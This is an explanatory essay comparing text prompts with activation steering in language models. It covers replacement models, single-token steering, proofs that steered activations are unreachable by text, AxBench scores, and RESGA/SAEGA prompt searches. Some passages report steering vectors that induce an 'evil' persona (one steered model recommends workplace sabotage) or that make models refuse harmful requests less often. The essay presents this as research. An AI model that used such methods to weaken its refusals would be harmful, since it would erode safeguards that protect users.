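The prefix formula describes one layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure what a prompt does to the activations of a whole model. Let $x$ be the original prompt, $x'$ the same prompt with an added request or added examples, and $y$ the response that the model writes to $x'$. They run the model on $y$ twice, once after each prompt, and subtract the activations $A_i$ at each response token $i$:

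$$\Delta_i = A_i(x', y) - A_i(x, y)$$

By definition, adding $\Delta_i$ to the unprompted activations reproduces the prompted ones at that layer, so prompting can always be written as steering. $\Delta_i$ depends on both prompts and on everything the model has written so far, so the useful question is whether something simpler can replace it.

Ordinary steering, the simplest replacement, assumes that every $\Delta_i$ has the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a shared direction plausible, but they found that the lengths vary widely. A prompt to be sycophantic strongly changed the activations of some tokens in Llama-3.2-3B's responses and barely affected others.

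Their *Prompt Steering Replacement* models keep the single direction $z$ but compute a strength for each token from its own activation:

$$A_i \;\leftarrow\; A_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w\cdot A_i + b)\,z$$

The training procedure fits $w$, $b$ and $z$, while $\alpha$ sets the overall strength as usual. If $w\cdot A_i + b$ is −0.5, 0.2 and 3.0 for three tokens, the replacement moves them by 0, 0.2 and 3.0 times $\alpha z$. Constant steering with the same average would move each token by about 1.07 times $\alpha z$.

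This design is consistent with the prefix formula, in which the prompt's share $\lambda$ depends on the token's query. But $\lambda$ also depends on how strongly the token attends to everything else, which the replacement can't access directly. Heyman and Vandeputte acknowledge that their assumptions don't hold for every instruction.

The replacement can act at one layer or at all of them. A single-layer replacement can reproduce the prompt's full effect only if the prompt has no further direct effect on later layers. The all-layer version applies a separate correction at each layer, and Heyman and Vandeputte train these corrections together so that errors in one layer don't disrupt the next. The training data are responses generated with the fuller prompt, and judges can filter out those that are incoherent or lack the behavior. Training minimizes either the squared difference from the prompted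 activations or the negative log-likelihood of the responses. The likelihood loss can control behavior better when the assumptions fit badly.

The editor could apply this to a many-shot prompt by letting $x'$ contain the 120 paragraphs. Each call would then use 12,000 fewer tokens, if one direction and one strength per token are enough to reproduce the style. The replacement would also reproduce the prompt's other effects, including any tendency to write about restaurants.

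### When one steered token can replace a prompt token

Heyman and Vandeputte approximate a prompt's effect by steering many tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, ask when changing a single token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token. In the running example, the prompt token has weight 2 and value 10, and the last content token has weight 1 and value 4. Suppose we leave out the prompt token and steer the last content token so that its weight becomes $1 + 2 = 3$ and its value becomes $(1\cdot 4 + 2\cdot 10)/3 = 8$. The output is then $(1\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 8)/4 = 6.5$, the same as with the prompt token.

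One vector $r$ has to produce both changes. Let $h_t$ and $h_p$ be the activations of the content token and the prompt token, and $a_t$ and $a_p$ their raw weights. Zhu and Zhu use

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first term gives the steered token the right value. The direction $z$ changes the token's attention score but not its value, so some choice of $c$ makes its attention weight equal $a_t + a_p$. The theorem requires only that such a direction exists, which is easy to satisfy for one head. With a model width of 4,096 and values of length 128, at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

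The other assumptions are more restrictive. The theorem covers one head in one layer, treats the query and the context's activations as fixed, and ignores token positions and the normalization that models apply before attention. In a real run, a prompt token changes these activations from layer to layer. Each head also has its own attention weights and needs its own mixture of the two values, so there may be no single $r$ that works for all of them.

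The vector also depends on the query it was built for. If a later token gives the prompt token a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, and the content weights stay at 1, the prompted output is $(2 + 4 + 5)/2.5 = 4.4$. The steered token still has the value 8, so even if its weight adjusted correctly to 1.5, the output would be $(2 + 12)/2.5 = 5.6$.

Zhu and Zhu prove that the match holds under any change to the query that preserves two ratios: the prompt token's weight relative to the content token's, and the factor by which steering multiplies the weight. For other changes, the error is at most proportional to the query's distance from those where the match holds.

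For a single prompt token, this leaves all but one or two of the query's dimensions free. Longer prompts leave fewer free. The keys of a 12,000-token many-shot prompt would probably span all 128 dimensions, and then the proof guarantees a match only for the original query. On OLMo 3 7B, with positions and normalization included, errors grew with distance from the matching set and tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens and the number of steered tokens. Steering more positions therefore doesn't make the imitation more robust.

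Zhu and Zhu also fitted an $r$ to all heads jointly and compared it with an ordinary mean-difference vector for safe behavior. The two had positive cosine similarity at every layer measured, which they describe in their appendix as partial alignment. This result gives only weak support for treating an ordinary steering vector as a compressed prompt.

### Hard cases

A learned word such as "~short", which Hewitt and colleagues trained, can equally well be called a soft prompt or a steering vector at the input that acts on one token. Suppose its training started from the embedding of "single". Then "Give me a ~short answer" leads to exactly the same computation as "Give me a single answer" with a vector added to the embedding of "single". The word adds a position compared with the bare question but alters an existing one compared with the sentence containing "single", so the third criterion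 depends partly on the baseline.

Part of the analysis of prefixes also doesn't apply to it, because it comes after the question. Its key and value are fixed in the first layer, but in later layers its position has attended to the question, so the information it passes on can depend on the question. Petrov and colleagues note that their results don't necessarily apply to soft prompts placed after the content.

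Adding the same vector $v$ to the embeddings of *all* tokens changes the same layer as a soft prompt does, but it acts like steering. It multiplies the relative attention weight of position $j$ by $\exp((W_Q v)\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})$, ignoring normalization, where $W_Q$ is the matrix that turns activations into queries. Suppose two positions have values 2 and 4 and equal weights, so the output is 3. If the factor is 1 for the first position and 3 for the second, the output rises to 3.5, even before counting the shift in the values themselves. A prefix can't change the relative weights of the content positions within the same layer. What a method can do in a given layer therefore depends on both where it enters and whether it changes the activations at the content positions.

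A stored cache is harder to classify because it may be impossible to tell how it was made. Loading the cached keys and values of a block of text is equivalent to prompting with that text, provided the positions match. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) joined separately built caches for Qwen3-8B and tested the model on 200 questions. Accuracy was 84.5% with correct positions and 78.0% with incorrect ones, compared with 84.0% when the model processed everything in one pass.

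But the saved numbers can also be edited. *Knowledge Packs* adds steering vectors to cached values and argues that no text could produce the resulting cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes both keys and values once, before the model starts to write. These edited caches alter existing positions, but they can be computed in advance and reused like a stored prompt. Stored prompts, edited caches and trained prefixes all have the same format, so someone who receives only the file can't tell which it is without knowing how it was made.

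Steering a single prompt token has a similar effect. A change to one token at layer 15 affects later tokens only through that token's altered keys and values in the layers above. The last prompt token is a special case, because its final activation also determines the first token of the response. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* applies its vectors to a few tokens at the start and end of the prompt, and describes them as working mainly through the key-value cache.

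Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, with an ordinary mean-difference vector. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the response, and could even change the format of a final answer that followed long reasoning. They can't say whether the influence persists in the model's internal state or in the words it has already written, which then guide the rest.

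### Which differences matter, and for what

Only the first criterion matters to someone who has to read a prompt or send it through a text box. By that criterion, a soft prompt belongs with steering, because neither is text. Within a single layer, whether a method adds positions or alters existing ones helps predict what it can teach. That difference becomes less clear across multiple layers, and neither a prefix nor a steering vector can do everything that weight training can.

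Timing matters most for side effects, because a vector added at every token keeps disturbing the model while it reasons or calculates. Anyone who switches from continuous to brief steering will probably need to tune again. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that the best direction for steering a whole response differs from the best direction for steering a few prompt tokens, so one vector can't simply replace the other. Zhu and Zhu reused ordinary vectors for brief steering with some success, but selected the strength separately for each duration.

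All four criteria matter when comparing prompting with steering, because the usual experiment changes them together. It compares a handwritten instruction with a vector added to every token at a middle layer, so a difference in scores could come from any of the four. The intermediate methods can separate their effects. Comparing a hard prompt with a soft prompt of the same length tests the restriction to real text. Comparing a vector trained at the input with one trained at a middle layer, both for the same token, tests the effect of the layer. Comparing steering on one token with steering on all tokens tests the effect of timing.

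## Whether a text prompt can reproduce a steered state

Comparing a prompt with a steering vector shows which one controls the output better, but not whether any prompt could put the model in the same internal state as steering. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu prove that, almost surely, no prompt can, and they look for counterexamples in three small models. The proof doesn't rule out a prompt that imitates the steered model's behavior from a different internal state.

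### The argument

Text can produce only a countable set of activations at a given layer. Every prompt is a finite string of tokens, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt gives one activation at its last token, which is a point in $d$-dimensional space. A countable set of points has zero volume in that space, even if the set is infinite.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) also proved, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, that different prompts almost surely have different last-token activations. They treat the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta^2 - 2$ is zero at just two values of $\theta$. For any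 two different prompts, they construct weights that give different activations, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Random starting weights therefore avoid the zeros with probability one, and gradient descent doesn't move the weights onto them. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activation.

"Almost surely" refers to this random draw of starting weights. The proof also idealizes training. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that this kind of guarantee doesn't cover common practices such as clipping gradients and updating weights in low precision.

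The last step concerns steering. Adding a vector $v$ to the activation $h_\theta(s)$ of a prompt $s$ reproduces the activation of another prompt $s'$ only if

$$g(\theta) = \|h_\theta(s') - h_\theta(s) - v\|^2$$

equals zero. Mishra and colleagues show that this has probability zero for any one pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

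### Random, averaged and matched vectors

The proof depends on where $v$ comes from. Suppose activations are single numbers and only four prompts exist, with activations A = 1.0, B = 2.3, C = 4.1 and D = 1.6.

Adding a random vector to A reaches another prompt only if the vector is exactly 0.6, 1.3 or 3.1. A vector drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of equaling any of these values. The probability would still be zero if there were infinitely many values, as long as they could be numbered in a list.

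A difference-of-means vector is computed from the same model's activations, so it isn't random. If B is the only positive example and A the only negative one, then $v = 1.3$, and steering A gives exactly B's activation. The theorem excludes this case by requiring at least two examples of each kind. With B and C as positives and A and D as negatives, $v = 3.2 - 1.3 = 1.9$, and the four steered activations are 2.9, 4.2, 6.0 and 3.5, none of which matches a prompt's activation. The general proof treats $v$ as another function of the weights and constructs weights for which $g$ isn't zero.

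It also assumes that the examples vary in length and that no position has the same token in every example of one kind. Mishra and colleagues say that every practical dataset meets these conditions. But prompts to chat models usually begin with the same tokens, which breaks the second condition as written. A different choice of weights would probably repair the proof.

Someone could also choose a vector that forces a match at one token. In the example, $v = 1.3$ moves A's activation to B's. Suppose the next token's natural activation is 0.4 after A and 2.0 after B. Steering then gives 0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7, not 2.0. Matching at both tokens would require the two prompts' activations to differ by exactly the same vector at each, which again has probability zero.

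Using a new vector at every token avoids this problem, which is why Heyman and Vandeputte could write any prompt as steering. But one fixed vector almost surely can't be written as a prompt. Zhu and Zhu's proof of an exact match doesn't contradict this, because the match is in the output of an attention head, not the activation of the steered token.

### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. One vector gave the model an "evil" persona, and another made it less likely to refuse requests. They tested each vector on ten prompts.

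They searched for matching text with SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so SipIt can work from left to right. It tries tokens in the first position until one produces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this takes at most about 2.6 million trials.

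SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations. With steered activations, it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. Mishra and colleagues then kept the token with the nearest activation at each position, even though it didn't match. This usually produced the original prompt, which the model answered as it ordinarily would. In one persona test, the steered model was asked how to get ahead at work and recommended sabotage. The text recovered from its activations was the same question, and without steering the model recommended clear goals and a strong network.

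This is weaker evidence than it may seem. SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, and simple geometry can explain why the nearest text is the original. If $r$ is the original token's activation and $r'$ another token's, then $r + v$ is closer to $r'$ than to $r$ only when

$$v\cdot(r' - r) > \tfrac{1}{2}\|r' - r\|^2$$

A vector at right angles to the differences between tokens never meets this condition, whatever its length. The test therefore shows that steering doesn't resemble swapping one token for another, but few people would expect a persona vector to work that way. Adding text before the question might come closer to reproducing the steered state.

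Mishra and colleagues tried to reproduce a steered state with prompts containing 1 to 64 demonstrations, each a request followed by a steered response. They compared activations on the same text in two runs, one with the steering vector and one with the demonstrations. With 32 or 64 demonstrations, Llama refused less often, but its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no demonstrations. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance rose only slightly. They identified refusals by stock phrases such as apologies, so a response that merely changed the subject also counted as a success.

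The distance can grow even when demonstrations move the model in the steering direction, because they also change the topic, the format and much else. Suppose that $v$ has length 1, and that the demonstrations move an activation by 0.8 along $v$ and by 2 at right angles to it. The distance to the steered activation rises from 1 to $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.01$, although the demonstrations have reproduced 80% of the vector. Measuring the change along $v$ separately would show whether the demonstrations moved the model in the steering direction.

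A few preliminary trials with other methods also found no match. When Mishra and colleagues used GEPA to search for prompts that matched steered responses, its prompts typically included part of the response and an instruction to repeat it. The model still didn't produce the steered response, and its activations didn't align with the steered ones. Llama could copy a steered response word for word when the prompt contained all of it, but its activations at those tokens still differed from the steered ones.

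Mishra and colleagues also fitted prefixes of 1 to 15 soft tokens to individual prompts, but the prefixes didn't reproduce the steered responses. The theorem doesn't cover soft tokens because they can take any value, so the set of activations they can produce is uncountable. The trials were small and illustrated mostly by single examples, and a short prefix may have failed only because its training went badly.

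### What exact inequality leaves open

The theorem applies to vectors of any length. Adding a random vector a millionth as long as a normal steering vector also almost surely produces an activation that no text produces, yet the model would almost certainly write the same response as it does without steering, so the original prompt already reproduces the steered behavior. A prompt may therefore produce the same behavior as steering even if no prompt produces the same activation. Mishra and colleagues warn against treating success with steering as evidence that a prompt could do the same, and they recommend measuring the two separately. This is good advice, but the experiments and common sense support it more than the theorem does.

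The proof also sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest one a prompt can produce. Fractions, for example, take up no length on the number line, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so their activations can't come arbitrarily close to every steered state, but they could still come close enough for practical purposes. If a prompt brought the activations at every relevant position near their steered values, the outputs would usually be similar too, because small changes in activations generally cause small changes in the model's probabilities. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

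The proof also doesn't cover finite precision. An activation of 2,048 16-bit numbers has at most $2^{32{,}768}$ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more prompts of 1,932 tokens than that, so some of them must share an activation, and counting alone no longer shows that no prompt can produce a steered activation. In practice, such collisions seem rare. In large samples of prompts, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits. Mishra and colleagues got similar results in their own tests on a 4-bit version of Llama.

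Exact equality is hard even to test, because the same prompt can give slightly different activations depending on which other inputs the computer processes with it. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a token as a match when its activation was roughly ten times closer to the target than the next-best token's.

### Equal behavior from unequal states

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering with the activations that a model naturally has while doing a task. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model ten examples of a task, with the outputs either correct or shuffled among the examples. The task was changing verbs to the past tense for Qwen and translating English into Spanish for Llama. They then tried to restore the right answer after the shuffled examples by changing activations at the last token:

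| Change at the last token | Effect in Qwen | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Copy the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add the steering vector, shortened to the natural difference | 0.007 | 0.017 |

The effect is the increase, relative to the first row, in the difference between the right answer's log-probability and an alternative answer's. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering therefore changed the answer without recreating the activations that occur naturally at that layer.

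In the reverse case, shown in the second row, giving the model the natural state at one layer and token wasn't enough to change the answer, presumably because later layers still drew on the shuffled examples. So a prompt that exactly matched a steered activation at one layer and token might still not produce the same response.

These results come from one task and layer per model, which Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked about as well as the one for the task, so part of the effect may not have been specific to that vector.

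In a separate experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to track a hidden value through a series of moves, then compared two interventions aimed at the same answer. Editing the stored value made the model apply the next move to the edited value 80% of the time in one version of the task. A steering vector produced the intended next value on 64% of new examples. But the two changes to the activations had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, so the vector mostly did something other than rewrite the stored value.

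Different states can also have the same effect because the output doesn't depend on every direction in an activation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that vectors in many directions can be added to a steering vector without changing the next-token scores, to a first approximation.

A text search can therefore aim for similar outputs instead of equal states. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a readable prompt that makes a given dataset as probable as possible. If a prompted model generated the data, the original prompt fits best on average, as in the evil-twins experiments. A steered model's data has no original prompt to recover, so the best prompt is probably only an approximation. Their search still found prompts that expressed the steered trait, though less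 reliably than with prompted models. Hu and colleagues also argue that two different prompts almost surely produce different output distributions, so even a slight rewording of a prompt would not reproduce its behavior exactly.

### Does this contradict the Bayesian account?

Mishra and colleagues say their result limits the account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which examples and steering both raise the log-odds of a behavior. They call that account a useful abstraction but argue that the two methods aren't equivalent inside the model. Both papers can be right because the log-odds is a single number, which the Bayesian account computes from an activation $h$ as $w\cdot h + b$. If an activation has 2,048 numbers, fixing the log-odds leaves 2,047 dimensions free. Examples and a steering vector can therefore make a behavior equally probable while producing activations that are far apart, as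 in the calculation with a shift of 0.8 along $v$.

The papers don't conflict, because the Bayesian account's formula doesn't require examples and steering to produce the same activation. Bigelow and colleagues warn that very strong steering pushes activations into a region where the model's belief is no longer defined. If the theorem is right, even weak steering almost surely moves activations outside the set that text can produce. Yet their formula predicted the effects of moderate steering well, so the belief seems to vary smoothly for some distance outside that set.

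A single probability describes most of the behavior when answers are one word long, but a house style involves many choices. A prompt and a steering vector could produce paragraphs that a judge is equally likely to accept but that differ in sentence length, openings and vocabulary.

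## Comparing optimized prompts with steering

A prompt and a steering vector can produce similar text from different internal states, so comparing how well they control a model requires scoring the text. Most published comparisons do this, but they use a prompt that a person or a language model wrote from a description of the target behavior. One 2026 study is closer to the editor's situation because it derives both its prompts and its steering vector from labeled examples.

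### The AxBench score

Much of the evidence comes from AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. A judge model gives each response a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($c$), how well it addresses the instruction ($i$), and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but the score is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 0 and 2 therefore give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the question. The overall score doesn't show which ratings were low, since ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, the same as ratings of 1, 2 and 1.

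Prompts outperformed steering in Wu and colleagues' comparison, even though they tuned the steering strength for each concept and gave the prompts no similar tuning. Across two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, written prompts averaged 0.894. ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect a concept and to produce it, averaged 0.543, and mean-difference vectors averaged 0.239. The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one but was no easier to steer.

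In the July 2025 blog post *On representation steering*, Wu wrote that newer steering methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but still trailed it, and advised researchers to always start with a prompting baseline. A month earlier, *HyperSteer* had reported matching prompting on AxBench. Its steering vectors come from a network that takes a written request for the concept as input, so the method needs a description of the concept, just as prompting does.

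### How steering caught up

Two methods from 2026 changed the ranking. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* trains the steering strength together with the vector and changes only the first two and last two prompt tokens. Heyman and Vandeputte tested their replacement models, which compute a separate strength for each token. The next table gives the AxBench scores. Written prompts have a different score for each layer because AxBench uses a different list of concepts for each layer.

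| Method | What it needs | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Description | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean-difference vector | Examples | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Examples | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens, likelihood loss | Examples | 0.758 | – | 0.859 |
| The same, contrastive loss | Examples and neutral responses | 0.803 | – | 0.905 |
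| Replacement at all layers, likelihood loss | Examples | – | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| Replacement at all layers, imitation loss | Examples and written prompts | – | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Vector from a network that reads a request | Description | – | 0.742 | 1.091 |

On Gemma-2-9B, only the last two methods beat the written prompt, and both depend on a description. The imitation loss compares the steered activations with those that a written prompt produces, so it needs a prompt that already works. The likelihood and contrastive losses need no description, so an editor could use them with a file of paragraphs. They beat the written prompt in two of their three results on the small model, but in none of the three on Gemma-2-9B. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because on Qwen2.5-32B, tested with only 100 concepts, the four-token vector with the contrastive loss scored 1.102 and the written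 prompt scored 1.060.

How researchers set a steering vector's strength can matter more than which loss they use. On Gemma-2-2B at layer 10, a vector trained for likelihood with its strength fixed at 1 scored 0.072. With the same loss, varying the strength during training and selecting it afterward gave 0.663, and training the strength together with the vector gave 0.736. Someone who had tried only the fixed strength would have concluded that such vectors don't work. Testing only an untuned prompt may be just as misleading about how well prompting works.

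Choosing better vectors also helped methods based on sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, most of them inactive at any given token. In AxBench, these features scored an average of 0.165. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and tuned the strength for each match. For several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B then worked about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. They describe AxBench as using one strength for all features, whereas Wu and colleagues write that they chose a strength for each concept. Their method starts from the features and looks for labels that fit, so it tests concepts the autoencoder has already found, and there may be no feature for a particular house style.

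### Where the new methods fall behind

The replacement models did less well on IFEval, which tests precise instructions about format. The version with the imitation loss, the best on AxBench, scored below prompting on all four models, by 5.6 to 23.7 points. The version with the likelihood loss did better, scoring about two points above prompting on Gemma-2-2B and below it on the other three models, though only clearly below on Gemma-2-9B (71.9% against 85.7%). Some IFEval instructions include a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single attribute vector can't represent. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that the imitation loss barely improved for several instruction types, which suggests that one direction per layer can't reproduce what those prompts do.

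Combining prompting with steering worked better than either alone. Prompting scored between 61.8% and 85.7% on the four models, while prompting plus a single-layer replacement scored between 83.2% and 93.1%. But coherence fell on every model, by 0.2 to 6 points.

For three personas, including a sycophantic one, Heyman and Vandeputte used a fairer way to compare the methods. They adjusted each vector's strength until the steered responses were as coherent as the prompted ones, then measured how strongly the responses showed the trait:

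| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Replacement at all layers, imitation loss | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Without this adjustment, a method could appear to control the trait better only because it had made the text less coherent.

### What control costs

A response can be coherent and still be wrong. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* therefore also tested arithmetic word problems while the model was under pressure to mention an unrelated concept. These are the percentages of correct answers:

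| Condition | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Written prompt | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |
| Vector on every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Both vectors in this table use the likelihood loss. The vector applied to every token made the models almost useless at arithmetic. The four-token vector did far less damage, but more than a written prompt, which also got the highest AxBench score on these problems. Steering was better than prompting at resisting user instructions to avoid the concept, and the every-token vectors resisted them best, so steering every token can also be an advantage.

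Zhu and Zhu compared written prompts with steering that lasted one or five tokens, on two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models. They measured control on five tasks and accuracy on exam questions or mathematics. Prompts did well at changing sentiment, making text polite, and putting the final answer to a mathematics problem in a box. Steering was better at controlling whether models refused harmful requests and at leaving the final answer unboxed.

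Zhu and Zhu suggest that the two formatting tasks had different results because models habitually box their answers, so one request matched the habit and the other went against it. If they are right, steering may be most useful to an editor whose style goes against the model's habits, such as a magazine editor who never lets a paragraph end with a summary. But this explanation rests on one pair of tasks, and nobody optimized the prompts, so a better request might have overcome the habit.

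### The description that the editor lacks

None of these studies fitted its prompt to the examples used to make the steering vector. Like the AxBench prompts, the persona and IFEval prompts stated the desired behavior, by naming a trait or a format. *What Can We Actually Steer?* prompted GPT-4 with role descriptions but steered Llama 3.1 8B, so its comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

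For a target defined by examples, these results may overstate how well prompting works, because the prompts used a description that the editor doesn't have. They may also understate it, because nobody searched for a better prompt or chose among several. The concepts also differ from a house style, since getting a model to mention a bridge is a different problem from getting it to write like a magazine. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels for autoencoder features, and they note that these labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader patterns.

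*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) used steering, with and without examples in the prompt, to improve the text that models generate in low-resource languages. For most models, steering helped less when the prompt contained examples, though Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 2 27B seemed to benefit from having both. The paper suggests that the examples had already moved the models toward human-written text, which left less for the steering vector to add.

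### RESGA and SAEGA

In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) fitted prompts and a steering vector to examples labeled as showing or lacking a persona. They introduced two prompt searches, RESGA and SAEGA, that target the model's internal states instead of its answers. RESGA uses the ordinary mean-difference vector. SAEGA builds a vector from the 20 autoencoder features whose activity differs most between the two kinds of example.

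The aim was to suppress the persona. The search puts a candidate prompt after a batch of questions, records the activation $e$ at the last token, and looks for prompts with a high value of

$$-\frac{e\cdot v}{\|e\|}$$

where $v$ is the persona vector. If $v = (1, 0)$, an activation of $(3, 4)$ scores −0.6 and one of $(-3, 4)$ scores 0.6, so the search favors prompts that turn the activation away from the persona. The search keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens, each with its own weight on fluency, and uses gradients to propose token changes over 1,000 rounds.

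Saini and colleagues tested these prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The tasks were sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinion), hallucination (choosing false answers to factual questions) and myopic reward (preferring short-term gains). The next table shows the percentage of questions for which the model gave the undesirable answer a higher probability than the alternative. The last three columns are averages over the three models.

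| Method | Sycophancy, Llama | Sycophancy, Qwen | Sycophancy, Gemma | Hallucination | Myopic reward | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 72.5 | 86.0 | 82.0 | 51.5 | 55.7 | 62.4 |
| Handwritten prompt | 70.5 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 55.5 |
| Steering vector | 54.5 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 48.3 | 48.8 | 56.1 |
| GCG | 55.8 | 73.5 | 58.7 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 53.6 |
| ProTeGi | 54.8 | 56.1 | 71.5 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 47.4 |
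| RESGA | 49.9 | 50.6 | 62.7 | 45.9 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| SAEGA | 49.8 | 50.0 | 70.7 | 45.6 | 36.8 | 46.4 |

The steering vector did about as well as a handwritten prompt, and all four optimized prompts did better on average. In this study, steering had no advantage when the prompts were also optimized on examples. But the study used a mean-difference vector, the kind that did poorly on AxBench. The stronger vectors trained by gradient descent might have matched the optimized prompts.

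The vector was more useful as a target for the search. GCG searched for tokens that directly improved the answers. RESGA, which used the vector as its target, had a lower error rate in eight of the nine combinations of task and model. Replacing the persona vector with a random direction removed most of the benefit. The vector is an average over many examples, so it may give the search a steadier signal than the answers to one batch of questions. An editor could try this by searching for a prompt that moves activations *toward* the mean difference between the magazine's paragraphs and the model's own.

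The results for sycophancy are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a drop from 79.24% to 49.90%, which matches the average for Llama and Qwen alone. With Gemma included, SAEGA lowers the average from 80.2% to 56.8%. Saini and colleagues count 50% as perfect, because the model then favors neither agreement nor disagreement, but a model that ignored the question and answered at random would also score 50%.

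Some prompts used a shortcut. The sycophantic answer was often labeled "(A)", and some RESGA prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to choose the other label. Swapping the labels at random would remove this advantage. Saini and colleagues also selected prompts by their validation performance and reported results on held-out validation splits. If they used the same questions for both, the reported error rates are somewhat too low.

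Most of the prompts that started from random tokens are unreadable. One for hallucination is "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena". Another, for sycophancy, is "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," which is fluent but has no visible connection to the task. Prompts that started from an English sentence are more readable. The search changed "Let us evaluate this claim purely based on objective evidence", which had an error rate of 72.06%, into "Let's examine the process step by step", which had an error rate of 59.35%. In the paper's six examples of this kind, the search lowered the error rate by between 4 and 19 percentage points.

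Using readable prompts may not have reduced performance much here. ProTeGi, which used GPT-4o to revise the prompt, came within two points of RESGA on average. But this may not hold for a house style, because it is harder to explain what is wrong with a paragraph that misses the style than with a sycophantic answer.

The prompts also changed the model's internal states less than steering did. The unmodified model had about 50 active autoencoder features per token, compared with 50 to 60 with SAEGA's prompts and more than 150 with the steering vector. This is consistent with steering producing activations that text does not.

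### A protocol for a fair test

These studies show what a comparison for the editor's paragraphs would need. It can use the splits, the rotation and the three seeds per method from the checking procedure described earlier. The following rules make the comparison fair.

1. **Give every method the same examples.** The many-shot prompt, the searched instruction, the token search, the soft prompt and the steering vector all use the same fitting paragraphs. If the vector uses the model's default paragraphs as negative examples, the other methods may use them too. Nobody supplies a description of the style, though a proposer may write one from the fitting paragraphs.
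2. **Give every method the same number of chances.** Each method enters 14 candidates, and each candidate writes one paragraph for each of the 40 selection inputs. This comes to 560 paragraphs per method. The candidates can differ as follows:

| Method | What the 14 candidates vary |
|---|---|
| Many-shot prompt | Number and order of the paragraphs |
| Searched instruction | Wording, from the best scores on the fitting paragraphs |
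| Token search | Starting text and weight on fluency |
| Soft prompt | Length, starting vectors and stopping point |
| Steering vector | Layer, strength and number of steered tokens |

3. **Report the cost of fitting separately.** A mean difference takes a few passes over the examples and a token search takes thousands, so forcing them to use equal computation would cripple one or waste effort on the other.
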